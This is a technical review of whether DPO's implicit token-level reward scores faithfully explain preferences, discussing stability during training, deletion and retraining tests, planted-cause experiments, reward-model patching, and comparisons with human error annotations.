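### How much the scores move without any scrambling

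Scores also change during an ordinary training run. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 preference pairs, saved it at 15 evenly spaced points, and scored the same 200 examples at each point. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest scores early in training were still among the largest late in training.

Se-DPO uses a small network to compute each token's credit. In a separate run, the early and final top fifths by this learned credit shared only 33.6% of their tokens, compared with the 20% expected from two unrelated rankings. The raw token score was more stable.

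Zhao and colleagues also looked at which scores fluctuate most. Over the second half of training, the variance of a token's score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, at that position. They explain that log-ratios are more sensitive where entropy is high, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose every candidate's logit, the raw number that a model turns into a probability, shifts by a small random amount of typical size $\tau$. The log-probability of a token with probability 0.9 then typically changes by between 0.10τ and 0.14τ, and that of a token with probability 0.001 by between 1.0τ and 1.4τ. Random changes to a model will therefore produce scores about ten times as large on the rare word. (The variance in this study comes from successive points in a single run, so it mixes noise with steady learning. Repeated runs with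 different seeds would separate them.)

Earlier work had found large scores on unimportant tokens such as punctuation. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is mostly noise from early training and fades. As evidence, they report that the rankings gradually settle, with the correlation between the learned credit and its final values rising from 0.493 to 1.

Some of that climb is unavoidable, since the last measurement compares the final credit with itself. Even scores that followed a random walk from zero would show a similar curve. Their correlation with their final values would be $\sqrt{f}$ after a fraction $f$ of training, which is 0.5 after a quarter and 0.71 after half. In the main experiments, the learning rate also falls towards zero by the end, so late versions of a model would resemble each other whatever they had learned. The tokens with the highest final credit are not the ones whose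 scores fluctuated most at the end, which is better evidence that the credit network isn't simply amplifying noise.

The timing experiments with Se-DPO are hard to interpret. Se-DPO runs ordinary DPO for a short period before the credit takes effect. The table shows how the length of that period affected one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's.

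| Share of training before credit begins | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| 4% | 28.8% |
| 20% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 25.2% |

If early scores are mostly noise, waiting longer should give better credit but leave less training time to use it. Zhao and colleagues also tried freezing the credit after the initial period, which gave only slightly better results than ordinary DPO. They conclude that credit has to keep evolving, but the credit they froze came from the stage of training they regard as noisy. A fairer comparison would freeze the credit from the end of a DPO run and then train again with it.

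Se-DPO improves most of the benchmark results. The next table gives the change from ordinary DPO to Se-DPO in four settings. PairRM and ArmoRM are the reward models that labelled the training pairs. AlpacaEval 2 is another set of comparisons with a GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench is a rating out of ten.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7% → 47.2% | 30.4% → 42.6% | 8.0 → 7.4 |
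| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 50.6% | 36.2% → 43.3% | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% → 34.2% | 23.2% → 28.8% | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 44.4% | 26.4% → 29.6% | 8.0 → 7.9 |

The larger model's MT-Bench rating dropped in both settings. With PairRM labels, it scored 9.6 for writing but only 3.9 for maths, 4.6 for coding and 4.5 for reasoning. A single wrong token can ruin an answer in those last three subjects, so a method that reliably located the decisive tokens should do well in them. With ArmoRM labels, the model's AlpacaEval answers were about 21% longer than ordinary DPO's, though it still led by 47.4% to 38.2% after a correction for length.

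Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a direct randomization test of DPO's token scores. The most useful addition for testing the claim that early noise fades would be a run on shuffled labels, with the rankings measured at the same 15 points. If the rankings settled just as smoothly in that run, the settling would not depend on anyone's preferences.

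## Tests that delete, replace or retrain on tokens

Deletion tests remove certain words from a response and check whether it still wins, to find out whether it won because of them. Unlike randomization tests, they alter the text rather than the model. Researchers often use deletion to check the words highlighted to explain a text classifier's decision. Deletion needs some care with DPO because the highest-scoring tokens are also the largest terms in the sum that the test measures.

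### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two measures of faithfulness. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the classifier's confidence falls when someone removes the words the explanation highlights. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when only those words remain. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency.

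With DPO, the margin takes the place of the classifier's confidence. Write $R(y)$ for the implicit reward of a response and $S$ for the highlighted tokens of the preferred response $y_w$. Let $y_w \setminus S$ be the response without those tokens and $y_S$ the response reduced to them. The rejected response stays the same throughout, so its reward cancels:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = R(y_w) - R(y_w \setminus S), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = R(y_w) - R(y_S).$$

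In the rejected response the direction reverses. Removing its lowest-scoring tokens should raise its reward and narrow the margin.

Both measures depend on how many tokens count as highlighted, so DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. A *deletion curve* gives more detail by plotting the output as tokens are removed, highest-ranked first. An *insertion curve* starts from an empty or neutral text and adds the tokens back in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. Unlike a probability, a margin can be any size, so the areas under these curves are hard to compare across pairs. Comparing several rankings of the same response is safer.

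One of those rankings should be random. On a task of checking claims against source texts, DeYoung and colleagues found that highlights based on attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, hardly better than the 0.034 for random highlights. LIME, which removes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them, reached 0.212. But a deletion test favors LIME because LIME also works by deleting words, and token scores have a similar advantage when the test measures the DPO margin.

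### A deletion test step by step

Suppose the preferred response has 50 tokens and an implicit reward of +0.60, and the rejected response has a reward of +0.10, so the margin is +0.50. We delete the five highest-scoring tokens from the preferred response, run the shortened response through both models and recompute the margin. We then restore the text and repeat this with the five tokens of highest reference surprisal, and again with many random sets of five.

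As with replacing a token, the effect of a deletion has two parts:

$$R(y_w) - R(y_w \setminus S) = \underbrace{\sum_{t \in S} s_t}_{\text{scores of the deleted tokens}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \notin S} (s_k - s'_k)}_{\text{change in the remaining tokens}}$$

Here $s_k$ is a token's score before the deletion and $s'_k$ its score afterwards. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Five tokens deleted | Their own scores | Loss on remaining tokens | Fall in margin | New margin |
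|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token scores | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 | +0.03 |
| Highest reference surprisal | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 | +0.12 |
| Random (average) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.39 |

The margin is a sum of token scores, so removing the five largest terms lowers it more than removing any other five. Deleting the top five tokens nearly eliminates the margin, which makes the token scores look clearly best, but 0.45 of that fall was certain before anyone ran the test. A DPO model trained on random labels would pass in the same way, because its scores also add up to its own margin.

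The column for loss on the remaining tokens shows how much the rest of the response depended on the deleted words. Here, deleting the surprising words causes nine times as much loss as deleting the high-scoring ones, and even deleting random words causes more. If real models behaved like this, deleting the highlighted words would remove the preference mostly by subtracting their own scores from the total, which would explain little about what the response depends on. A deletion test on token scores should therefore report the deleted tokens' own scores separately from the loss on the remaining tokens.

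Deleting an early token can change more scores, so the random sets should match the top-ranked set in position, and preferably in reference surprisal. If deleting the high-scoring tokens still causes a larger loss on the remaining text than deleting the matched tokens, the scores carry information about influence that surprisal and position don't explain.

### Why rescoring complicates the result

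After a deletion, a text classifier gives the shortened text a new score. An implicit reward also depends on how well the policy and reference models predict every token after the gap, so a deletion that leaves awkward text can change the reward margin between the two responses for reasons unrelated to quality.

Suppose a response contains "Rayleigh scattering of sunlight" and someone deletes "scattering". Before the deletion, both models gave "of" a probability of 0.5, so the score for "of" was zero. Now that "of" directly follows "Rayleigh", the reference model gives it 0.004 and the trained model 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, the score becomes $0.1 \times \ln 0.25$, or −0.139, which is more than a quarter of the margin in the example. This counts as lost reward, but it comes from the difference in the probabilities the two models assign to "of" in a broken phrase.

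One control is to check which tokens' scores change. If the changes are concentrated on the one or two tokens after the gap, they probably come from the broken grammar. If deleting "Rayleigh" instead lowers the scores of "wavelengths" and "blue" two sentences later, those scores probably depended on the deleted word. Another control is to make the same deletions with a DPO model trained on shuffled labels. The changes in its implicit reward would show how much two slightly different models disagree about damaged text when neither has learned anything about preferences.

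This problem affects sufficiency more than comprehensiveness. Keeping only the top 10% of tokens leaves a string of disconnected words, to which both models assign a tiny probability. The implicit reward is then a small difference between two very large negative log-probabilities.

### Text unlike anything the model saw

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised the general form of this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. An input with parts removed comes from a different distribution than the training data, so if the model does badly on it, the cause may be either the lost information or the unfamiliar input.

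They measured how large the second effect can be. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of every picture with a uniform colour. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed for the task had survived, but the original network couldn't use it.

The proposed remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network, and measures how far accuracy falls. Under this test, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, although they had looked effective without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better than random.

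For DPO, one would delete the top-scoring tokens from every response, retrain from the same reference model, and test on new pairs shortened in the same way. The deletion rule must not depend on which response won. If it removed high-scoring tokens from preferred responses and low-scoring tokens from rejected ones, the new model could learn to identify the winner from the kinds of tokens that were missing.

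*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that ROAR concerns which inputs matter to a model's accuracy, not which matter to a specific prediction. Even a well-run version would test whether the highlighted tokens help to predict preferences across a dataset, while a heat map is about one pair. Hooker and colleagues also point out that accuracy may not fall if other inputs carry the same information. A polite response usually contains several signs of politeness, so a new model could predict the preference without the one that the original model relied on.

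Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of this argument. They say that for one particular trained model, the reason the output changed is unambiguous, since only the input changed. They object instead that a model's response to unfamiliar text depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

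One study compared five ways of removing words from the input of text classifiers. Cutting the words out, or setting their internal representations to zero, often hurt accuracy more than replacing them with a special mask token or blocking the model's attention to them. Filling the gaps with likely words predicted by another model did worst in many cases, often by more than ten percentage points. These replacements may have hurt accuracy more by changing the text's meaning than by making it unfamiliar to the classifier, since a likely word can easily turn a positive review into a negative one.

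Blocking attention works less well for token scores. A decoder-only model, which writes text from left to right, predicts each token at the position of the token before it. Blocking attention to a token hides it from later positions, but the model still predicts the next token from the blocked token's own position.

Hase and colleagues recommend training the model on damaged text from the start. They added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed and the same label. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged text. The best comprehensiveness score that a random search could find fell by as much as 24 points, so a good part of the earlier scores had come from how the models handled unfamiliar text. The approach is riskier with DPO, because a preference label may no longer be right once most of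 both responses has been removed. It would also produce a different model from the one whose heat map needed testing.

In their experiments, a baseline that tried random sets of words and kept the best gave better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, using about 1,000 runs of the model. Token scores need much less computation, only one run of each of two models, but someone who wants to know which few words a particular margin depends on could search for them directly.

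### Removing the same amount from each ranking

A comparison between explanations is also unfair if one removes more text than another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this fault in two existing measures for language models. The measures blank out the internal representation of each prompt word at random, with a lower probability for words with higher attributions, rather than deleting a fixed number of words. They then record how much the model's next-token predictions change.

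A method that gives high values to everything therefore keeps more of the prompt. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. So the random attributions scored 0.132 on the sufficiency measure, higher than the best established method tested, which scored 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's values to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%. Random attributions then came last for sufficiency on both main models they tested. But for comprehensiveness on a Llama model, random attributions still beat three of the eight other methods, including attention weights. Most methods beat random attributions only when more than half of the words were kept.

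Deleting exactly 10% of the tokens under every ranking controls the number of words removed but not how much information they carry, since five names and numbers carry more than five articles and commas. Matching the sets by reference surprisal partly corrects for this. Huang and Chan also ran a version that keeps the model's attention pattern from the original text. On the DPO margin, this would separate the loss of a word's content from changes in how the two models process everything else. They acknowledge that blanking out representations still creates inputs unlike natural text.

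### Interventions on explicit reward models

Fluent rewriting avoids most of the broken grammar. He and colleagues used it for their paired additions and removals. Before each edit, a separate step finds the phrases that express the feature, so that the editor can leave the rest unchanged. On 50 pairs, an AI judge rated the additions 9.6 out of 10 on average and the removals 9.3. Without the phrase-finding step, removals averaged 8.0.

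An edit can score well for being small and still change more than one thing. In one example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the rambling response seems to say that cattle have wings. To test whether direct answers get higher rewards, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the added sentence is also the first clearly correct statement in the response, which could also explain the increase. In another example, the editor added a question asking which type of wave the user meant and also removed an irrelevant question about the moon. The reward rose by about 2.5, and either change could be responsible.

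If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, an explanation would also pass both the addition and removal tests about 25% of the time by chance. When He and colleagues tested the fixed-attribute method of Jiang and colleagues, it passed both in 19 to 23% of cases. GPT-4o's 35 to 38% looks less impressive when compared with the chance rate. The improvement from training an explainer on test results seems solid, though. On one reward model, explainers from three training runs with different random seeds passed both tests 42.9%, 44.5% and 44.1% of the time.

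The same procedure would work on token scores. An editor would remove what the highest-scoring phrase expresses while keeping the response fluent, and we would then recompute the margin. A second edit that kept the meaning and changed only the wording would show how much of the effect came from the wording.

In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, Nadaf (2026) intervened inside the model instead of in the text. An explicit reward model computes its output from an internal state that is the sum of contributions from all its layers, so one can divide the reward exactly among the layers' components, just as the chain rule divides an implicit reward among tokens. To find which components causally affected the reward, Nadaf used *activation patching*, which replaces each component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measures the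 change in reward.

The two rankings of 64 components did not agree, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 on one reward model and −0.03 on another. For a pair about helpfulness, the exact division gave the largest shares to the last three layers (5.6 for the final one), but patching had its largest effects in the first layers (up to 30.3) and almost none in the last ones.

Nadaf's explanation is that early layers supply information to everything after them, whereas other parts of the model can compensate for a change in a late layer. Similarly, an early token in a response can influence hundreds of later tokens and still have a score near zero. The correlations come from six comparisons, one pair for each of three qualities in each model, so their exact values mean little, but they do show that an exact division of a reward can be a bad guide to what the reward depends on. Dividing the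 reward took about 10 seconds per pair and patching took about 30 minutes, which may explain why people are tempted to treat the division as an answer to both questions.

### Planting the cause

In all of these tests, nobody knows in advance which tokens the model relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by choosing the important tokens themselves. They inserted invented words into copies of some training examples for a text classifier and set the labels according to those words. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the harder versions, a word counted only if a second word was also present, or the order of two words determined the label.

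Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the planted words. Classifiers trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of new planted examples correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly. Nothing else in those examples predicted the label. Bastings and colleagues could then count how many of the planted words each explanation method ranked at the top.

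The results varied widely by model and by kind of cause, so a method that works in one case may fail in another. On BERT, a widely used language model, the size of the gradient found 99% or more of the planted words on most datasets and 87% on the worst. On an older type of network, it found only about half of the words in the two-word versions. On that older network, multiplying the gradient by the input found every planted word in the single-word versions but just 35% of the words in one two-word version. With integrated gradients on BERT, the share of single planted words found in film reviews ranged from 28% to 99%, depending on which neutral text served as the baseline.

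A version for preferences could use two marker words, A and B. One would first fine-tune the reference model on responses that contain the markers, without preference labels, until it assigns A and B equal probability in the same places. This step keeps the markers from standing out just because they are rare. One would then add synthetic pairs, with labels that depend only on the markers, to a real preference dataset and run DPO on the mixture. The trained model should rank nearly all new synthetic pairs correctly, and a model trained without the synthetic pairs should do no better than chance.

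The optimal scores can be calculated in advance. The table uses $\beta = 1$, a reference model that gives each marker equal probability, and a reward of 1 for following the rule.

| Planted rule | What decides the winner | Optimal scores |
|---|---|---|
| The response with A wins | The marker | +0.38 for A, −0.62 for B |
| The response whose two markers match wins | Both markers | 0 for the earlier marker, +0.38 or −0.62 for the later one |
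| A tag in the prompt determines whether A or B wins | The tag and the marker | None for the tag, +0.38 or −0.62 for the marker |

Token scores should pass the single-marker test easily, because DPO raises the probability of the word that decides the label. The matching rule is much harder, because an early A is as likely to end in a match as an early B. The early token therefore doesn't change the response's chance of being preferred and scores zero, even though replacing it would turn a preferred response into a rejected one. A perfectly trained model's heat map would highlight only the later of the two causes. In the prompt-tag test, half of the cause is in the prompt, which has no token scores.

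Many real preferences follow rules like these. A joke may suit a light-hearted question but not a sad one, and a conclusion is good only if it follows from the argument before it. Reporting only the single-marker test would therefore make token scores look better than they are.

### Training only on the highest-scoring tokens

The best-developed experiment on DPO's token scores tests whether they are useful for training, not whether they faithfully explain preferences. In Selective Preference Optimization (SePO), Yang and colleagues first train a small "oracle" model with ordinary DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs and use its token scores to rank every token in the dataset. They then train a second, often much larger model on only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one.

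They compared SePO with four methods that use every token: DPO, its variant IPO, and two methods that need no reference model, RRHF and SimPO. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, which has 500 questions.

| Model trained | Before training | DPO | Best of the four | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% (RRHF) | 4.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% (DPO) | 6.3% |
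| Pythia 6.9B | 4.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% (DPO) | 10.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.6% (SimPO) | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% (SimPO) | 15.5% |

SePO had the highest win rate for all five models, leading by 0.6 to 1.0 points. With 500 questions, a win rate near 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so no single lead is convincing. Leading on all five is stronger evidence, although the models share the same questions and training pairs. SePO did less well in maths and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens interrupts the logic of a solution.

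The quality of the ranking affects the outcome. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model won 5.0% of comparisons before training. It won 14.8% after training on tokens chosen by a 1.4-billion-parameter oracle, but only about 5.7% with a 70-million-parameter oracle. DPO on all tokens reached 12.8%. Oracles trained on too little of the preference data also chose tokens badly, and TinyLlama then ended up worse than before training. These results suggest that a good oracle's scores contain some information that is useful for training.

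### Whether a useful score is a faithful one

The gain has several possible explanations, so it does not prove that the selected tokens are the ones that made responses better or worse.

One is the loss function, which SePO changes along with the choice of tokens. Its loss, like SimPO's, has no reference model and averages over tokens instead of adding them up. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 2 7B's length-corrected win rate was 7.8% with DPO, 13.6% with SimPO and 14.4% with SePO, so most of the improvement over DPO could come from the loss. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens kept, the same model's win rate levelled off at about 14.7% once they kept half or more. Keeping 90% of tokens, which is hardly any selection, therefore worked as well as keeping half.

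Selecting tokens may also help by reducing noise. Many tokens, such as articles and commas, may have no consistent relation to the labels, and leaving them out would make each training step less erratic. The selected tokens would then include the useful ones without being the reason for any particular preference. Training on fewer tokens may also change the model less, which helps when the data are poor. On an older, lower-quality dataset, DPO reduced the Arena-Hard win rate of Llama 2 13B from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. SePO could have done this by selecting the tokens worth learning from, or just by limiting how much the poor data changed the model.

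Length could also play a part. Yang and colleagues suggest that SePO can leave out the token that ends a response when its score is unsuitable, so the model doesn't learn to copy the length of every training example. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't be evidence about the coloured words.

Yang and colleagues do not report a run with randomly chosen tokens. The weak result with the 70-million-parameter oracle suggests that keeping an arbitrary 30% of tokens would not be enough, but a poor oracle might choose worse than chance. Control runs that all use SePO's loss and keep 30% of tokens could distinguish between most of these explanations.

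| Tokens kept | Meaning of a result as good as SePO's |
|---|---|
| Random | Training on fewer tokens is enough |
| Highest reference surprisal | Concentrating on unexpected words is enough |
| Selected by an oracle trained on shuffled labels | The gain does not depend on anyone's preferences |
| SePO's selection, with every end-of-response token added back | Dropping end-of-response tokens was not the reason |

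TIS-DPO included a control of this kind, and random weights did far worse than equal ones. He and colleagues also ran one when they used their explanations to make reward models harder to fool. On a benchmark of superficial tricks, further training aimed at the weaknesses they had found raised one model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on the explanations.

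Retraining on only the top-ranked inputs is a lenient test of a ranking. When Hooker and colleagues changed ROAR to keep the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, it barely distinguished good rankings from bad ones. SePO also keeps the top-ranked tokens and trains on them. A stricter test would remove the top 30% of tokens, train on the rest and measure how much worse the model became.

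Even if SePO passed all these controls, its results would still measure how much a second model improved, as judged by GPT-4o on new questions, whereas a heat map is supposed to explain why the oracle's margin favours one response over another. Training on a token can be very effective even if removing that token would not change the oracle's ranking of that pair.

### Which tests cover token scores

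The table lists the tests by what researchers applied them to.

| Test | Applied to |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Text classifiers (DeYoung and colleagues; Hase and colleagues) |
| Removal followed by retraining | Image classifiers (Hooker and colleagues) |
| Removal with a controlled share of words | Attributions to the prompts of language models (Huang and Chan) |
| Planted causes | Text classifiers (Bastings and colleagues) |
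| Rewriting in both directions | Verbal explanations of explicit reward models (He and colleagues) |
| Activation patching | Components of explicit reward models (Nadaf) |
| Training on selected tokens | DPO token scores (Yang and colleagues) |

Only the last row concerns DPO's token scores, and it measures their usefulness. The training experiments with TIS-DPO and Se-DPO also measure usefulness. Rafailov and colleagues inserted errors into a summary and reported which words were coloured, but they did not report how removing those words changed the margin.

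## Agreement with what people point to

Much of the published support for treating token scores as explanations consists of example responses, coloured by score, in which the highlighted words are the ones a reader would have picked. A few selected examples can't show how often this happens. To measure it, researchers can have people mark the bad parts of many responses and check whether the low scores fall in the same places. This tests whether the scores are plausible, not whether they are faithful, but plausibility may be enough for a reader who only wants help finding mistakes.

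### The published coloured examples

The best-known examples come from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In the altered-salary example, the poster had asked for between 38k and 45k and was offered 38k. In the second example, the poster is a runner recovering from shin splints, and the wrong words in the summary are "busted knee". In the third, the poster is choosing a video camera, and the wrong word is "iPhone". In all three cases, the colours marked the errors, and the model gave the accurate summary the higher implicit reward.

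It is less clear what scores the errors received. They must have scored lower than the words they replaced, because the altered summary ranked lower and its other tokens hardly changed. Rafailov and colleagues explain that darker colours mean higher scores and write that the model "correctly highlights the erroneous statements", which might suggest that the errors scored high. The errors' scores could still be positive. If "38k" scored +0.10 and the erroneous "250k" scored +0.02, the altered summary would lose 0.08 and rank lower. The discussion of the example doesn't give the sign, which a reader who saw only the altered summary would need to tell an error from a merit.

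The errors in these examples are also unusual in that each contradicts the post, or at least has no basis in it, so anyone who compared the summary with the post would find the same words. Nobody reports asking annotators to choose between the accurate and altered summaries. The colours show that the model can react to a factual error, but not why a person preferred one ordinary summary to another.

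Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, found much less contrast. In their example, the model has to sort the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and then give the first number in the sorted list. Ordinary DPO gave nearly uniform scores to the tokens of both responses, although a few errors in the rejected one, such as "13", scored lower. Their method, DPO-BMC, gave a higher score to "descending order" and penalized the wrong tokens more clearly.

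DPO-BMC trains for roughly this result. A language model corrects the rejected response, and the training loss then puts extra weight on the tokens that differ between the two versions. On the held-out pairs, DPO-BMC ranked the preferred response first 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for ordinary DPO, so the sharper colours came with only a small gain in accuracy.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, coloured the tokens of a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem by reward. DPO gave large scores to line breaks in both solutions but not to important numbers such as "$7" and "$133". Their own model, Q-RM, which computes token rewards without a reference model, gave a high score to a correct "0.05" and a low one to an incorrect "$135". Q-RM's scores look more sensible, but DPO was better at telling right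 solutions from wrong ones on test pairs.

Chen and colleagues also rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero before colouring them. This makes two models easier to compare, but it removes the original zero point. A line break with a slightly negative score would appear positive if most other tokens scored lower.

These examples don't contradict one another, because the models and tasks differ. Pythia learned to judge summaries of a text it could see, while the DPO model that Chen and colleagues tested was based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and learned from right and wrong maths solutions. But in all three papers, the researchers selected the examples. Jiang's and Chen's teams were promoting replacements for DPO's scores, so they had a reason to show pairs on which DPO looks bad, while Rafailov's team had a reason to show ones on which it looks good. A few hundred responses chosen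 at random would be more informative than any of these examples.

### Finding the first wrong step

Maths solutions make a larger test possible, because experts can usually say where a solution goes wrong. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions by twelve language models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Experts with doctoral-level training in maths marked the first wrong step of each solution or declared every step correct. They didn't mark later errors because steps that follow a mistake are hard to judge. If a solution has $x = 2$ instead of $x = 3$, the algebra that follows may be valid and still lead to a wrong answer.

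Even here, people often disagreed. Three experts checked each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The first three experts had all agreed on only about half of the flawed solutions kept from the two hardest sets of problems.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: how often a model finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution, and how often it reports no error in a sound one. A model that never reports an error scores 0. Choosing at random among the steps and "no error" would score about 13.

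*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares two implicit models with models that have a separate output for judging steps. The implicit models were trained with the method of Yuan and colleagues, which derives a reward for each step from the same log-ratio as token scores. The table averages the results over the four sets of problems in ProcessBench, and every model in it has about 7 billion parameters.

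| Model and training labels | First error found | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit model, first training stage | 31.5% | 31.1% | 31.2 |
| Implicit model, second training stage | 34.1% | 29.0% | 31.3 |
| Steps labelled by whether a continuation succeeds | 30.6% | 64.7% | 40.1 |
| Steps labelled by a language model | 31.1% | 96.6% | 46.5 |
| Steps labelled by people | 41.7% | 89.7% | 56.5 |
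| Final model of Zhang and colleagues | 62.7% | 88.8% | 73.5 |

The implicit models did better than chance, but they rejected about 70% of the sound solutions. They found the first error in a flawed solution about a third of the time, compared with 42% for the model trained on people's step labels. Most of the difference in F1 between these models therefore comes from false alarms. (The two percentages are linked, because a model that reports errors more readily will catch more of them and also raise more false alarms.)

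False alarms were more common in longer solutions. Sound solutions to the school problems have about five steps, and the implicit models accepted 42 to 44% of them. Sound solutions in one of the olympiad sets have about nine steps, and the models accepted only 18 to 20%. If each sound step independently had a 15% chance of looking like an error, $0.85^5$, or 44%, of five-step solutions would pass and $0.85^9$, or 23%, of nine-step solutions, close to the observed rates. In a heat map of a sound solution, at least one step would usually look like a mistake.

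A comparison between two of the other models suggests one reason. Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions in two ways. In the first, a language model continued the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. In the second, a language model judged directly whether each step was correct. Models trained on the two sets of labels found the first error equally often, but the model trained on the continuation labels rejected 35% of sound solutions, compared with only 3% for the model trained on direct judgments.

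Zhang and colleagues explain that whether a step is correct differs from how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A correct step in a very hard problem may leave little chance of success, and a wrong step may do no harm if a later one repairs it. Under the soft-value reading, token scores also measure a change in the expected outcome, so they should have the same weakness. However, some of the implicit models' false alarms may have come from their training data, which differed from that of the other models, or from the threshold below which a step counts as wrong.

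Training on whole solutions may be a disadvantage for both implicit and explicit reward models. Zhang and colleagues applied an explicit reward model with 72 billion parameters to each solution step by step, and it reached an F1 of only 38.9 despite being about ten times as large.

Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are especially difficult for such models. In the hardest set of problems, experts found an error in 259 of the solutions with a correct final answer (51.8%), compared with 3.5% for the school problems. The two implicit models located the first error in 20% and 21% of these 259 solutions, compared with 28% for the model trained on people's step labels and 56% for the final model of Zhang and colleagues. Training only on final answers does little to teach a model to penalize an error that did not affect the answer.

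In a separate set of solutions, both implicit models gave their lowest score to the final step more than 40% of the time. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, it would fall on the final step of an eight-step solution 12.5% of the time. The choice of $\beta$ may be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues recommend 0.05, and in the earlier example with the wrong product, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 made the final answer score worse than the original mistake. But $\beta$ can't be the only explanation, because two models that don't use log-ratios also gave their lowest score to the final step more than 40% of the time.

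These results are weaker evidence about DPO than they might seem. The two implicit models learned from labels that marked whole solutions right or wrong, not from preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues published the results in January 2025, and both models are small by current standards. A wrong step also isn't necessarily a reason to prefer another response. Someone who checks only the final answer will accept a solution with an error that doesn't change that answer. A model that has learned this person's preferences should not give the error a low score, so a poor result on ProcessBench could even be a sign that its rewards are faithful.

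A fairer test of DPO would use only flawed solutions that annotators had rejected because of the error, and measure how often the lowest-scoring step is the first wrong one. This needs no threshold, so false alarms on sound solutions would not affect the result.

### Passages that annotators liked and disliked

For ordinary writing, the closest match to a token-level heat map is a text where people have highlighted what they liked and disliked. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) collected such highlights for 277 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The prompts asked for analysis or proposals based on a restaurant review, a news article, a Wikipedia page or a research paper.

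Annotators saw two responses to each prompt. They highlighted passages in both, ticked reasons for each highlight from a prepared list, and then said which response was better. They were told to imagine directing someone else's attention to what they had liked or disliked. Annotating a pair this way took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than choosing a response without highlighting.

Having people highlight before they choose helps, because they can't be defending a recorded choice, although they may already have a favourite. In Wu's experiment, people justified a choice after making it, and many defended a response they had rejected. Highlighting first might also change the choice, if it makes people read more closely.

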